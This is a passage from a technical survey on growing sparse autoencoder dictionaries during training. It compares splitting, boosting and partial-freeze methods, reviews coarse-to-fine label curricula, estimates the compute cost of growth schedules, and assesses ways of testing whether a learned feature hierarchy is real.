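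Whether that difference grows depends on the data, as it does for Rose's pairs of codevectors. If specializing is useful, gradient descent pushes the two copies further apart. Otherwise, they may stay close together, leaving the extra unit redundant.

Copying units at random wastes many of them. Splitting steepest descent, a method from 2019, works out in advance which units would benefit. Write σ(θ) for a unit's activation with incoming weights θ, and replace the unit with two half-weight copies, one at θ + δ and one at θ − δ. Their combined activation is

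½σ(θ + δ) + ½σ(θ − δ) ≈ σ(θ) + ½δᵀ*H*δ

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the activation. The first-order changes cancel, so a split can lower the loss even when no small change to the original unit would. For each unit, the method finds the shift δ that lowers the loss most, and it splits the units with the largest predicted improvement.

Cascade-correlation (1990) adds new units without copying old ones. The network starts with no hidden units and trains until its error stops improving. It then trains several candidate units, each to make its activations correlate as strongly as possible with the remaining error. The best candidate joins the network, its incoming weights stay fixed from then on, and the output weights train again. Each new unit also receives the activations of the earlier ones, so it can build on them.

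Splitting refines an existing unit, while cascade-correlation adds units to capture whatever the current network misses. These added units need not be finer versions of old ones.

Researchers have also grown language models, mostly by adding layers. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) built a model with 7 billion parameters from copies of a smaller trained one. The grown model reached the same loss with 194 billion tokens as an ordinary model did with 300 billion. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) found that growth can also change what a model learns. Models grown by stacking did better on reading comprehension and math than ordinary models with a similar loss. An SAE grows by widening its single layer of latents, so neither result is much evidence of how well a grown dictionary would do.

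### Coarse labels before fine ones

Instead of changing the network, one can make its task more detailed over time. Stretcu, Platanios and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning*. Their method works like this:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and measure how similar its final-layer weights are for each pair of classes.
2. Group similar classes into clusters, and group those clusters into larger ones, to form a tree.
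3. Train a new network to name only the correct cluster at the top level of the tree.
4. Move down one level at a time, keeping all the weights, until the network has to name the exact class.

The network has an output for every class from the start, so the output layer doesn't have to grow. At a coarse level, it adds up the probabilities of all the classes in a cluster, so mistaking an oak for a pine doesn't increase the loss if both belong to "tree". The coarse stages took about 5–10% of the training time.

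On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the curriculum improved accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Gain from curriculum | Gain from all levels at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 35.9% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.2% | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| WideResNet | 80.1% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to dictionaries because its networks trained on every level of the tree throughout, much as a Matryoshka SAE trains all its prefixes together. Learning the levels in sequence worked better for all four networks, but the advantage was small for the most accurate one. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, ResNet-18 gained almost nothing from the curriculum.

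The choice of groups mattered. On artificial images of colored shapes, with 500 images per class, grouping similar classes raised accuracy from 39% to 55%. Random groups made no clear difference, and grouping dissimilar classes lowered accuracy by about 4 points. So the benefit doesn't come just from starting with an easier task, and a bad early hierarchy could do harm.

In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) trained networks on 30 classes such as "dog" and "banana", which belonged to 10 broader classes such as "mammal" and "fruit". Networks that learned the broad labels before the specific ones were the best at recognizing images with added noise or blur. Networks that learned the same labels in the reverse order were less robust, so the order mattered as well as the extra labels.

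### What coarse labels leave out

A network trained only at the coarse stage can miss rare features. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) prove this for a simple two-layer network in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*. In their model, an image consists of many patches, each showing a feature shared by a broad class, such as "cat", a feature of one subclass, such as a breed, or noise. Easy images have both kinds of feature. Hard images lack the broad-class feature, so the network can identify them only from the subclass feature.

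The network trains only on easy images. With coarse labels, it learns to classify new easy images almost perfectly but still misclassifies a substantial share of hard ones, no matter how long it trains within practical limits. With fine labels, its error rate is close to zero on both.

Frequency is part of the reason. If there are 100 breeds of cat, the common feature appears on every cat and the feature of a given breed on only 1% of them. The common feature is enough to predict the coarse label, so training on coarse labels does little to teach the network the breed features. With fine labels, the breed's feature appears on every image in its class and becomes as easy to learn as the common one. The later version of this work, *Why Fine-Grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), keeps this conclusion.

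Results on real images were similar. Hong and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet-21k with labels from different levels of WordNet, then on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. Final accuracy was 72.8% after starting with 38 classes, 77.5% with 519 and 82.5% with 21,843. A network that skipped the first stage reached 77.9%. But on photographs of plants and animals, accuracy on 11 broad groups eventually fell as the first-stage labels became finer.

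These results are consistent with the ones on curricula, because Stretcu and colleagues spent most of the training on the full set of classes. The proof also overstates what coarse training loses, because it assumes that all features are perpendicular and that there are no hard training images. In the experiment by Ahn and colleagues, a network trained only on the 10 broad labels still contained a lot of information about the 30 specific classes. A linear classifier applied to its activations identified the specific class 80% of the time, compared with 87% for a network trained on those classes.

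Training on fine labels can make a network worse at a coarse task. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, mostly with small networks that sorted images into two broad classes. Finer labels helped when there was little data for the size of the network. With more data or a smaller network, training directly on the two broad classes worked better.

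The outcome also depended on how the classes were grouped. When the task was separating animals from vehicles, fine labels never helped, probably because the network could solve it without telling cats from dogs. When one group was cats and trucks and the other was dogs and cars, the network needed the finer boundaries anyway, and fine labels helped consistently. Natural hierarchies are more like the first case, so a network that has to separate animals from plants may gain little from learning to tell trout from salmon at the same time.

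### Eight classes and human judgments

Training on coarse labels can also make the similarities a network represents between things more like those people perceive. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (May 2026) trained image networks on 2 to 64 classes and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000.

To create the labels, they found the directions of greatest variation in the activations of an existing vision model. Splitting the images at the median along the first direction gives two classes, adding the second gives four, and adding the third gives eight. They then trained networks from scratch on these labels.

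The test used 4.7 million judgments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Networks trained on eight classes matched these judgments better than those trained on 1,000, and better than much larger models such as CLIP and DINOv3. The advantage held for 82% of the 1,854 objects. A network trained on coarse labels with about 1% of the images still did better than one trained on 1,000 classes with all the images.

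The labels had to be meaningful. Networks trained on eight classes, based on whether things are natural or artificial, large or small, and indoors or outdoors, also did better than those trained on the 1,000 classes. So did networks trained on WordNet labels, as long as there were at least ten classes. A separate test compared the networks with activity in the visual areas of human and monkey brains. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values matched that activity less well than an untrained network did.

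The coarse labels changed how the network organized its activations, rather than just making it discard fine detail. When Mehta and Bonner reduced the activations of a 1,000-class network to their few strongest directions, the match with human judgments stayed lower than for a coarse network reduced in the same way. This fits the earlier finding that the hierarchy in ImageNet classifiers partly fades late in training.

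The finding concerns similarity, though, and a network trained on only eight classes can't be expected to classify inputs into a thousand. Mehta and Bonner suggest following the coarse stage with finer labels but leave that for future work. In their main experiments, the coarse labels also came from models trained with much more detailed signals.

### What carries over to a sparse dictionary?

The practical techniques carry over best to SAEs. One can add a latent without changing the output, nudge two copies of a latent apart to see whether they diverge further, and use the remaining error to choose where to add latents. The splitting rule for networks also has a simple version for SAEs.

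Suppose a latent has encoder weights *w* and direction *d*. Replace it with two half-strength copies, one with encoder weights *w*/2 + ε*u* and direction *d* + ε*e*, and the other with minus signs in place of the plus signs. Here *u* and *e* are directions we can choose, and ε is small. As long as both copies stay active, their contributions add up to the original one plus

2ε²(*u* · *x*)*e*

The split lowers the reconstruction error if this extra term tends to point the same way as the error that remains. (This ignores the sparsity constraint and the fixed length of the directions.)

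For example, a latent that covers birds, (1, 1, 0), and fish, (1, 0, 1), equally often reconstructs both as their average, (1, 0.5, 0.5). The remaining error is (0, 0.5, −0.5) on birds and the opposite on fish. Choosing *u* and *e* along (0, 1, −1) gives an extra term that reduces the error on both. One copy starts to specialize in birds and the other in fish.

But if the two vectors continue, they end up at (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Each now includes "animal", and no latent represents animals in general. This is the right result for a codebook, because each input gets only one codevector and the two new ones cover every case. In an SAE, where several latents can be active together, it is the feature splitting that a hierarchical dictionary is meant to avoid. Keeping a general "animal" feature would require a third latent and some reason for it to stay active on birds and fish.

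Adding latents for the remaining error, as cascade-correlation does, avoids splitting the parent latent. The parent would stay in place, and a new latent would represent the contrast between birds and fish. If latent strengths can't be negative, the contrast would need two new latents, one for each side. The sparsity penalty could still merge them with the parent later if the parent remained free to change.

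The variance rule also needs adjusting for SAEs. A codebook represents each input with a single codevector, so its clusters split along whatever varies most. Suppose half the sentences about animals are in French, independently of the animal, and the "French" direction has length 2. The variance along that direction is 1, compared with 0.5 for the contrast between birds and fish, so as the temperature falls, the animal cluster would split by language before it split into birds and fish. An SAE can have a separate latent for French, which removes that variation, so the rule for SAEs should use the variance that remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents.

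Sparsity also isn't a substitute for temperature, because a high temperature makes a codebook ignore small differences, while a limit on active latents restricts how many directions the SAE can use on one input. A tight limit can favor one very specific latent over several general ones, as the "robin" example showed, so starting with strong sparsity and relaxing it would not necessarily produce coarse features first.

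Label curricula are the hardest to copy for SAEs. Coarse labels remove fine distinctions from the task, but an early SAE with few latents still has to reconstruct the whole activation, which leads to hedging. Training the first latents on averages over groups of similar inputs would still leave some fine features in the target, because even the average over all animals contains some "bird" and some "fish", as the earlier hedging example showed.

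## What happens when a sparse dictionary itself is grown during training?

There is very little direct evidence. Researchers have widened ordinary autoencoders during training, started a large SAE from a small one, and trained a series of SAEs on each other's errors. But nobody seems to have published a large controlled test comparing a grown SAE with fixed-size and Matryoshka SAEs of the same final size and sparsity, all trained on the same data.

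The smaller experiments suggest that latents from one dictionary can be a useful starting point for training another, but they don't show that general latents stay general as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary may not start with general features, because an SAE tends to first learn whatever reduces error the most.

### Growing an ordinary autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder passes each input through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer numbers than the input, and reconstructs the input from those numbers. It has no sparsity constraint, so every unit in the bottleneck can be active at once.

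Widening the bottleneck during training seems to work well. *Developing Autoencoder* (Kong, Elpelt and colleagues, 2026) compared networks grown this way with ordinary autoencoders and with ones that started from the directions of greatest variation in the data. The grown networks had better-ordered features and sparser activations, and classifiers that used their bottlenecks were more accurate. The units added last contributed the most to classification, so the earlier ones evidently left out much of what separates the classes.

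The idea came from young ferrets, whose brain activity varies along only a few dimensions at first and along more of them over the next few weeks. *Low-dimensional sensory representations early in development facilitate receptive field formation* (Kong, 2024) reported that starting with a smaller bottleneck made later learning faster. The grown autoencoder learned a mixture of simple and complex visual features, while the ordinary one learned mostly complex, finely detailed ones. *Unpriortized Autoencoder For Image Generation* (2019) had already used a similar method, holding most of the bottleneck at zero and gradually releasing it so that the network would learn the most important content first.

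A linear autoencoder shows why growing suits a bottleneck. With *m* units, it reconstructs best by capturing the *m* directions of greatest variance. For the four items of the organism tree, one unit learns the contrast between animals and plants, and two more units add the contrasts within each group. The first unit is still part of the best solution after the others are added, so it doesn't need to change. An autoencoder that starts with all three units reconstructs the items just as well, but each unit may be an arbitrary mixture of the three contrasts.

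SAEs lack this property. In the earlier example with animals, birds and fish, the best single latent points along (1, 0.43, 0.43), but no optimal three-latent dictionary includes that direction. After growth, either the old latent has to change or the new ones have to compensate for its direction.

A fixed-size autoencoder can also learn coarse structure first. *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis* (2026) describes one with a single bottleneck unit, trained on points that form two crescents. Its reconstructions started as a rough curve and gradually gained detail. The early appearance of coarse features in a grown network therefore doesn't alone show that growing it made a difference.

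### Starting a large SAE from a small one

*Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting* describes a small experiment on GELU-1L, a language model with one layer. An SAE with 512 latents had one for hyphens in phrases like "long-standing" and "60-day". The aim was to get an SAE with 4,096 latents to split it into several, including one for the hyphen in words like "multi-millionaire". Some of the larger SAEs started with the small SAE's weights, and some trained only on text that strongly activated the hyphen latent:

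| Starting weights | Training text | Runs that split the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Small SAE, with the hyphen latent left out of the loss | All | 1 of 3 |
| Random | Filtered | 3 of 3 |
| Small SAE | Filtered | 3 of 4 |

Filtering the text seems to have mattered more than the starting weights. The size of the effect is surprising, because the filter kept about 72% of the data. With three or four runs per setting, some of the difference could be luck.

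Starting from the small SAE made the loss fall faster. One run split the latent after 26.2 million tokens, compared with 2 billion in other runs. But that run also used filtered text, and the study didn't measure how soon a randomly initialized SAE would have reached the same point.

The old hyphen latent still responded most strongly to hyphens for the first few batches, but then other latents overtook it. This is desirable if the goal is to split a latent, but a coarse-to-fine dictionary would lose the parent latent. Some of these runs left the old latent out of the loss, which forced others to take over, so they are weak evidence about ordinary training.

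Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso ran a better-controlled test when they measured hedging by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE. Their results suggest that a parent latent that mixes features can become purer after the dictionary grows, if the parent is free to change. The measurement left out encoder weights, so it can't show whether the old latents also stopped firing on some of the inputs that used to activate them.

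### Training new latents on the remaining error

The largest related experiment comes from Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*. They used boosting, a standard technique in which each new model learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones:

1. Train an ordinary SAE, then freeze it.
2. Subtract its reconstruction from every activation.
3. Train another SAE of the same size on what remains.
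4. Repeat until there are eight SAEs, and add up their reconstructions.

This method is much like growing a dictionary in eight equal stages while freezing the old latents. One difference is that each new encoder reads the remaining error instead of the original activation. Gadgil and colleagues contrast the method with SAE Boost, which adds one extra SAE to correct errors on a specialized kind of text.

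The baseline was one large SAE with as many latents as all eight SAEs combined and comparable sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, boosting explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for the large SAE. Boosting was also more stable across training runs. The average similarity between a latent and its closest match in another run was 0.58 with boosting and 0.27 with the large SAE. Boosting also explained more variance and was more stable on GELU-1L and Pythia-160M.

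Boosting doesn't save computation the way growing might. If each of the eight SAEs trains on all the data, together they need about as much computation as the large one, and they have to train one after another. But the last latents see as much data as the first, unlike in a dictionary grown within a single run.

The evidence for a coarse-to-fine order is thin. Gadgil and colleagues had a language model describe latents from the first and last SAEs and concluded that the first ones were broader. In their Pythia-160M example, the latent from the first SAE covers programming and technical terms in general, and the one from the last covers specific terms like "syntax error" and "Java". But in their GELU-1L example, the first latent responds to the word "where" and the last to technical terms and symbols in equations, which is hardly a narrower version of the same concept. The published comparison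 has only one pair for each model.

Boosting also had no clear advantage at capturing general concepts in single latents. The researchers trained a classifier on the single best latent for each of four tasks, such as recognizing the topic of a news article. The boosted SAEs did slightly better than the large SAE on two tasks, the same on one and slightly worse on one. Letting the classifier use a second latent helped the boosted SAEs more than it helped eight SAEs trained independently, which suggests that boosting spreads a concept over several latents.

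Freezing the early latents has a cost that the animal example makes visible. Suppose the first SAE has one latent, along (1, 0.43, 0.43), which then stays fixed. These errors remain for the next SAE:

| Features present | Remaining error (animal, bird, fish) |
|---|---|
| Animal only | (0.27, −0.31, −0.31) |
| Animal and bird | (−0.05, 0.55, −0.45) |
| Animal and fish | (−0.05, −0.45, 0.55) |

Because strengths can't be negative, the next SAE needs three latents to remove these errors without using an offset. One is for birds, one is for fish, and one corrects the first latent's error on all other animals. The dictionary then has four latents where three would have been enough, and the "animal" latent is still a mixture.

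### Keeping a core and retraining the rest

It is possible to freeze only part of a latent. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, carried a small core of latents from one SAE to the next. Each cycle works like this:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The core contributes to every prefix.
2. Score each latent in the core and the first prefix by how much it affects the model's next-token predictions.
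3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This becomes the new core.
4. Start a new SAE with the core's encoder weights, which stay frozen. Everything else starts again at random, including the core's own directions and offsets.

The score for latent *i* on one token is

|*f*ᵢ (*g* · *d*ᵢ)|

where *f*ᵢ is the latent's strength, *d*ᵢ is its direction, and *g* is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation. This estimates how much the loss would change without the latent. The researchers took a high percentile over many tokens, so a latent could score well by having a large effect on a small share of them.

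After seven cycles, 197 latents were in both of the last two cores. New SAEs built on them did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including absorption. But when few latents were active, the latents were much harder for a language model to describe.

As a check, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE whose core had random encoder weights. The random core's latents gradually fell out of use, while the selected core stayed active throughout training. This shows that encoder weights from a finished SAE can remain useful when the rest of the dictionary is new. But random weights are a weak baseline, so the check doesn't show that seven cycles select a better core than one cycle would.

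Many latents carried over from one cycle to the next when the limit on active latents was 160 or 320, but few did at 20 to 80, and training could collapse at 640. Many SAEs have an L0 of around 40, where this evidence suggests the most useful latents would change a lot between cycles.

This method trains the full dictionary from the start of every cycle, so it doesn't grow the dictionary, and finding the core takes far more computation than training a single SAE. It also selects latents for their effect on predictions, not for how general they are. The most relevant part here is the partial freeze, which fixes what a latent detects but lets the latent's contribution to the reconstruction change.

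In the animal example, that would partly solve the problem. If the encoder weights stay at (1, 0.43, 0.43), the latent can't turn off on birds while staying on for other animals, which rules out full absorption. Its direction can become pure "animal" once there are latents for birds and fish. But its strength would be 1.43 on a bird and only 1 on an animal that is neither a bird nor a fish, so the "bird" latent would have to subtract the excess by pointing partly away from "animal", with a cosine similarity of about −0.4.

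### What does a fixed-size SAE learn first?

Growing the dictionary imposes an order on an SAE's training, but an SAE with a fixed-size dictionary already learns features in an order that depends on how often they occur and how large they are. Neither is the same as how general the features are.

Vafaii and colleagues calculated the effect of frequency for a simplified case in which the SAE already knows which latents should be active. For a single latent that fires on a fraction ρ of inputs, ordinary gradient descent shrinks the error in its direction in proportion to

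*e*^(−ηρ*t*)

where η is the learning rate and *t* is time. A latent that fires a tenth as often takes ten times as long. In the artificial data they used, the most common feature appeared on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%, so by this rule the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 800 times as long as the fastest.

Most SAEs train with Adam, which takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients. Under similar assumptions, this reduces the gap to at least the square root of the original factor, or about 28, so rare features still appear much later.

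Their experiments fit this. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 200 million examples from this artificial data, with one latent available for each of the 16,384 true features. The average F1 score for detecting features was about 0.45 overall but 0.30 for the rarest quarter, and more than 1,500 latents were dead. The researchers' method, BeFOND, which corrects for frequency, reached 0.28 on the rarest quarter after only 1,000 updates. Versions of it that learned the dictionary by ordinary gradient descent still scored lower after 100,000 updates, even though the researchers tuned each version separately. So the update rule is part of the reason rare features are learned late. But BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK SAE on the same amount of data.

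These scores group features by frequency, not by their level in a tree, so they don't show that parents come before children. If frequency alone determined the order, a parent would probably come before its child, because it is at least as common.

Differences in feature length can reverse that order, as they can in a Matryoshka SAE. Suppose a parent feature appears on 30% of inputs with length 2, and its child on 15% with length 10. The parent accounts for 1.2 of the squared error and the child for 15, so the best single latent has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the child and only 0.20 to the parent.

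A dictionary that grew from one latent would therefore learn the child feature first, with the parent merged into it. The next latent would learn the parent only where the child is absent, which is absorption. It's unclear how often a child is this much larger than its parent in real models, but the example shows that adding latents gradually doesn't guarantee that the general ones come first.

### Can the path of training change the result?

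Growing changes only how an SAE reaches its final size. If training always found the lowest-loss solution, two SAEs with the same final size and objective would reach the same loss however they started.

In theory, adding a general latent first does little to protect it. In *HiPACE*, whether children are kept or dropped depends on the sparsity penalty and on the size and number of the children, not on which latents came first. Absorption doesn't depend on the order either, since the loss falls steadily as children absorb an intact parent.

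In practice, however, training may not reach the best solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occurred only alongside others. None of the SAEs recovered all the true features, and none merged a parent with its child. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with latents that resembled no single feature. The typical cosine similarity to the nearest true feature was 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times as many latents were active as the data required.

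If SAEs don't settle at the lowest loss, a different starting point could lead to a better dictionary. Plascencia's 200 random starting points all led to the same kind of result, but Plascencia didn't test starting from a smaller trained dictionary. The finding may also be specific to the settings tested, which were 10 of 165 planned combinations. On Bussmann and colleagues' artificial data, the ordinary SAE did reach an absorbed solution, in which a parent latent stayed off whenever its children were active.

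### Choices in a growth procedure

A procedure for growing an SAE has to settle at least five things, and each of them can go wrong.

**When to add latents.** Training could add new latents on a fixed schedule or when the error stops falling. If it adds them too early, the old latents are still changing, and old and new may compete for the same features. But waiting longer won't make the general latents purer, because the mixed latent is the best solution in a small dictionary, and more training only brings the SAE closer to it.

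Starting with a larger dictionary would help more, since hedging is worst in small ones. But a much larger one may already have split some of the general features that growth was supposed to protect.

Splitting the latents with the most accumulated error, as in Tree SAE's rule for moving dead latents, favors those that fire often, even if they have no clear meaning. Dividing the error by the number of times a latent fires avoids this but may favor very rare latents, whose children would have few examples to learn from. A high error also doesn't show that a parent has subtypes. For example, the error on "animal" inputs might come from the text being in French, and a new latent for French doesn't belong under "animal". The alternative is to train new latents on the total remaining error, as boosting does, and look for their parents afterwards.

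New latents that start with random weights may never fire, and exact copies of a parent stay identical unless something nudges them apart. One option is to point each new latent toward the SAE's current errors, although a few unusual inputs could then determine where it starts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that setting a latent's encoder weights equal to its direction was one of two important steps for preventing dead latents. When Vafaii and colleagues reset dead latents in some of their comparison SAEs, they also cleared the optimizer's record of past gradients, which would otherwise distort the first updates.

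TopK also complicates function-preserving growth, which needs new latents to start with almost no effect on the output. A new latent that activates weakly won't be among the *k* strongest, so it gets no training signal from the reconstruction, while one that activates strongly replaces an old latent and changes the output.

One of the BatchTopK SAEs in the same study used a rule that could help. In every batch, it first kept each latent's strongest activation, then filled the remaining places with the strongest of the other activations. With 16,384 latents and an average of 45 active on each of 1,024 inputs, this reserves up to about a third of the places. Applying the rule only to new latents would reserve fewer, but it would also make some of them fire where they aren't useful.

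Growing a dictionary involves choosing whether to freeze the parent latents when their children are added. Frozen parents stay mixed with their children, but children can absorb parents that are still being trained. One compromise is to freeze only the encoder weights. Another is to use a Matryoshka loss that still requires the old latents to reconstruct the input by themselves. This loss still rewards parents for mixing in some of their children, and the procedure then differs from ordinary Matryoshka training only in that the coarse latents start training earlier.

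Representing "robin" takes one active latent when the dictionary contains only "organism", but three once it also has separate latents for "animal" and "bird". If the limit on active latents (L0) doesn't rise, training gives the SAE an incentive to merge them. If the limit starts high, the early latents may fire too widely to have a clear meaning.

When Leask and colleagues used stitching to go from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, L0 rose whenever they inserted latents with new information.

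A higher limit might also keep parents active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, using the first letters of words as the general features. When a more specific latent was active, the general one was also active 41% of the time with an L0 of 40 and 91% with an L0 of 160. Part of the increase could be coincidence, because latents that fire more often overlap more by chance. The paper also compared finished SAEs, so it doesn't show that raising the limit during training would bring back a parent that has already been absorbed.

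Another approach is to exempt the old latents from the limit, as Martin-Linares and Ling did for their core in the main experiments. Parents and children then don't compete for places, but the parents can become active on most inputs.

### What would growing cost?

No one has measured how much a full growing procedure reduces computation, but a rough estimate is possible. Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. If an SAE spends a fifth of its training steps at each of these sizes, and the computation per step is proportional to the number of latents, its average size is 23,757 latents. Training would then take about 36% of the computation needed to run the same number of steps at 65,536 latents.

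This saving reduces the training data for the latents added last. The final stage adds 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary, and trains them on only a fifth of the data. In a run of 500 million tokens, one of these latents would get about 100 examples of a feature that appears once per million tokens, instead of 500. If a latent needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the rarest feature it can learn in the final stage is five times as common as the rarest it can learn in an ordinary run.

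Other schedules reduce this problem but save less:

| Schedule | Computation compared with full size throughout | Data seen by the last latents |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal stages | 36% | 20% |
| Three equal stages, starting at 14,336 latents | 56% | 33% |
| Four stages of 5% each, then 80% at full size | 84% | 80% |
| Four stages of 20% each, then a complete run at full size | 116% | 100% |

The method in the bottom row takes longer than ordinary training, so it would make sense only if growing the dictionary produced better features. It would still be faster than Matryoshka training with five prefixes, which takes about 50% longer than ordinary training.

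These figures cover only the SAE. Growing the dictionary doesn't reduce the compute needed to produce the activations, because the language model must still run on every token. The figures hold only if the SAE doesn't need extra steps to recover each time new latents are added.

A short final stage can still sometimes achieve a lot. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, kept the dictionary size fixed but changed the loss for the last 25 million tokens, so that the SAE also learned to preserve the language model's predictions. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions makes those predictions worse, and this stage reduced the damage by 20–50%. But several kinds of fine-tuning gave similar gains that were not additive, which suggests that they all corrected the same simple error. Learning thousands of rare features from a few examples each is probably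 much harder.

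## How can one tell whether a learned hierarchy is real?

No single test is enough. The most common one checks whether the parent fires whenever the child does. It accepts some unrelated pairs and rejects some real ones. Synthetic data has a known tree to compare against, but it is simpler than a language model's activations. Retraining an SAE from different random weights exposes latents that arose by accident, but some mistakes recur in every run.

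Checking the hierarchy matters for grown dictionaries because growing produces a tree even when the features don't form a hierarchy. For example, a latent for French that was added under "animal" would still be recorded as its child, even though French is not a kind of animal.

### Does the parent fire when the child does?

Activation coverage is the share of the inputs that activate the child on which the parent also fires. A latent that fires on nearly everything gets a high score as the parent of almost any child. Suppose one latent fires on 98% of tokens, regardless of their meaning, and a "bird" latent fires on 2,000 tokens. By chance alone, the first latent would also fire on about 1,960 of those tokens, for a coverage of 98%. Its coverage of latents for "invoice" and "Tuesday" would be about the same, so with a threshold of 90% it would count as the parent of almost every latent.

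One correction is to divide the coverage by how often the parent fires overall. The dense latent then scores 1, the value expected by chance. A parent that fires on 0.5% of tokens, including every token where its child fires, scores 200.

The meaningless latent that Cao and colleagues found was less extreme, firing on 20% of tokens. Chance would give it only 20% coverage, yet it had perfect coverage of most latents with a clear meaning. This may be partly because it came from a Tree SAE, where a child can fire only if its parent does. In any gated design, a latent's assigned parent has 100% coverage of it by construction, so the score can't show whether their meanings are related.

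The correction doesn't help with their "time" latent, which isn't dense but fires weakly on words like "Republican". Ignoring weak activations would remove that false child, but it could also remove real children, because a partly absorbed parent fires weakly on them too. A fully absorbed parent doesn't fire on its real children at all, so an "animal" latent that stays off for birds has zero coverage of "bird" even though it is the right parent.

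Grandien and colleagues, working with SAEs for images, add further requirements. A parent's inputs should be more varied than its child's, and children of the same parent should resemble each other. The parent should usually fire at least as strongly as the child, and its strength should rise with the child's. A dense latent easily meets the variety requirement, but its children would have little in common. The "time" latent would probably fall short of the strength requirements on political words. But these scores are averages over the whole hierarchy, so a good score can hide many bad links.

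### Does the parent help to represent the child?

Cao and colleagues propose a reconstruction condition to use alongside coverage. Let *v* be the direction that represents the child's concept in the network. The score is

min(*v* · *d*(child), *v* · *d*(parent))

where *d* is a latent's direction and all the vectors have length one. Both latents have to point partly toward the concept. If *v* for birds points equally along "animal" and "bird", separate latents for the two each have a similarity of 0.71 with it, so the pair scores 0.71. With "plant" as the parent, the score would be zero.

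This condition can't detect absorption. An absorbed "bird" latent points along animal plus bird and matches *v* exactly, but the parent's similarity is still 0.71, so the score stays the same even though coverage falls from 100% to zero.

The condition also isn't enough by itself. One of Cao and colleagues' latents fires on "Mon" and "Poly" as prefixes that indicate a number. Its direction is closer than the "time" latent's to the concept direction for a "Monday" latent, probably because "Monday" also starts with "Mon". Coverage is needed to rule out the prefix latent.

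Finding *v* is difficult in practice. Cao and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate the tokens that activate the child from all other tokens, and use the probe's weights as *v*. The probe learns whatever the latent fires on, so if a "bird" latent doesn't detect birds well, *v* will be a poor direction for birds.

The result may also depend on how the probe is trained. If animals are rare in the text, the average bird differs from the average token about equally along "animal" and "bird", which gives the *v* assumed above. But in the noiseless example, a probe that separates birds from everything else as cleanly as possible needs only the "bird" direction, so the true parent has a similarity of zero. The child's encoder weights cannot replace the probe, because Cao and colleagues show in a simplified model that these weights end up nearly perpendicular to the parent's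 direction.

To apply the condition, they sampled 100 parents per SAE and checked whether the parent's and child's directions were both among the five most similar to *v*. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in other SAEs. However, their analysis shows that the Tree SAE's loss pushes pairs toward meeting this condition, which explains part of their advantage.

### Links between dictionaries of different sizes

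The diagrams that trace latents from a small SAE to a larger one use masked cosine similarity, which is the cosine similarity between two latents' activations on the tokens where the candidate child fires.

Using activation strengths doesn't solve the problem of dense latents. Suppose the child's strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an unrelated latent fires at a constant strength on every token where the child fires. Their masked cosine similarity is 0.87.

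Cao and colleagues tested four versions of the measure. The best one recorded only whether each latent fired, not how strongly. It equals the square root of activation coverage, so it ranks possible parents in the same order as coverage does and makes the same mistakes. Bussmann and colleagues call their diagrams "targeted explorations" of latents that may show absorption, which is a more modest claim than having found the network's hierarchy.

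### Asking a language model

A language model can also describe each latent from examples that activate it, then judge whether the child's concept is a kind of its parent's.

Some evidence suggests that language models can compare latents sensibly. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) matched latents from separate training runs and had a model rate the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58 received an average rating of 8.3, while those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. But recognizing that two latents are alike is easier than deciding which is more general.

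A description can also hide absorption. An "animal" latent that never fires on birds may still look like an animal latent from its examples, so the model would approve a link from "animal" to "bird" even though the "animal" latent doesn't fire when the "bird" latent does.

Even good descriptions of an SAE's latents don't show that the network has learned anything. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly at predicting when those latents fire.

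The wording of the question matters too. Grandien and colleagues count "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis", although a racket isn't a kind of tennis. A model asked whether the child is a kind of the parent would reject that link, while one asked whether the two are related at all might accept almost any pair. A sensible control is to mix in pairs with randomly chosen parents, without telling the model which pairs come from the learned hierarchy.

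### Data with a known tree

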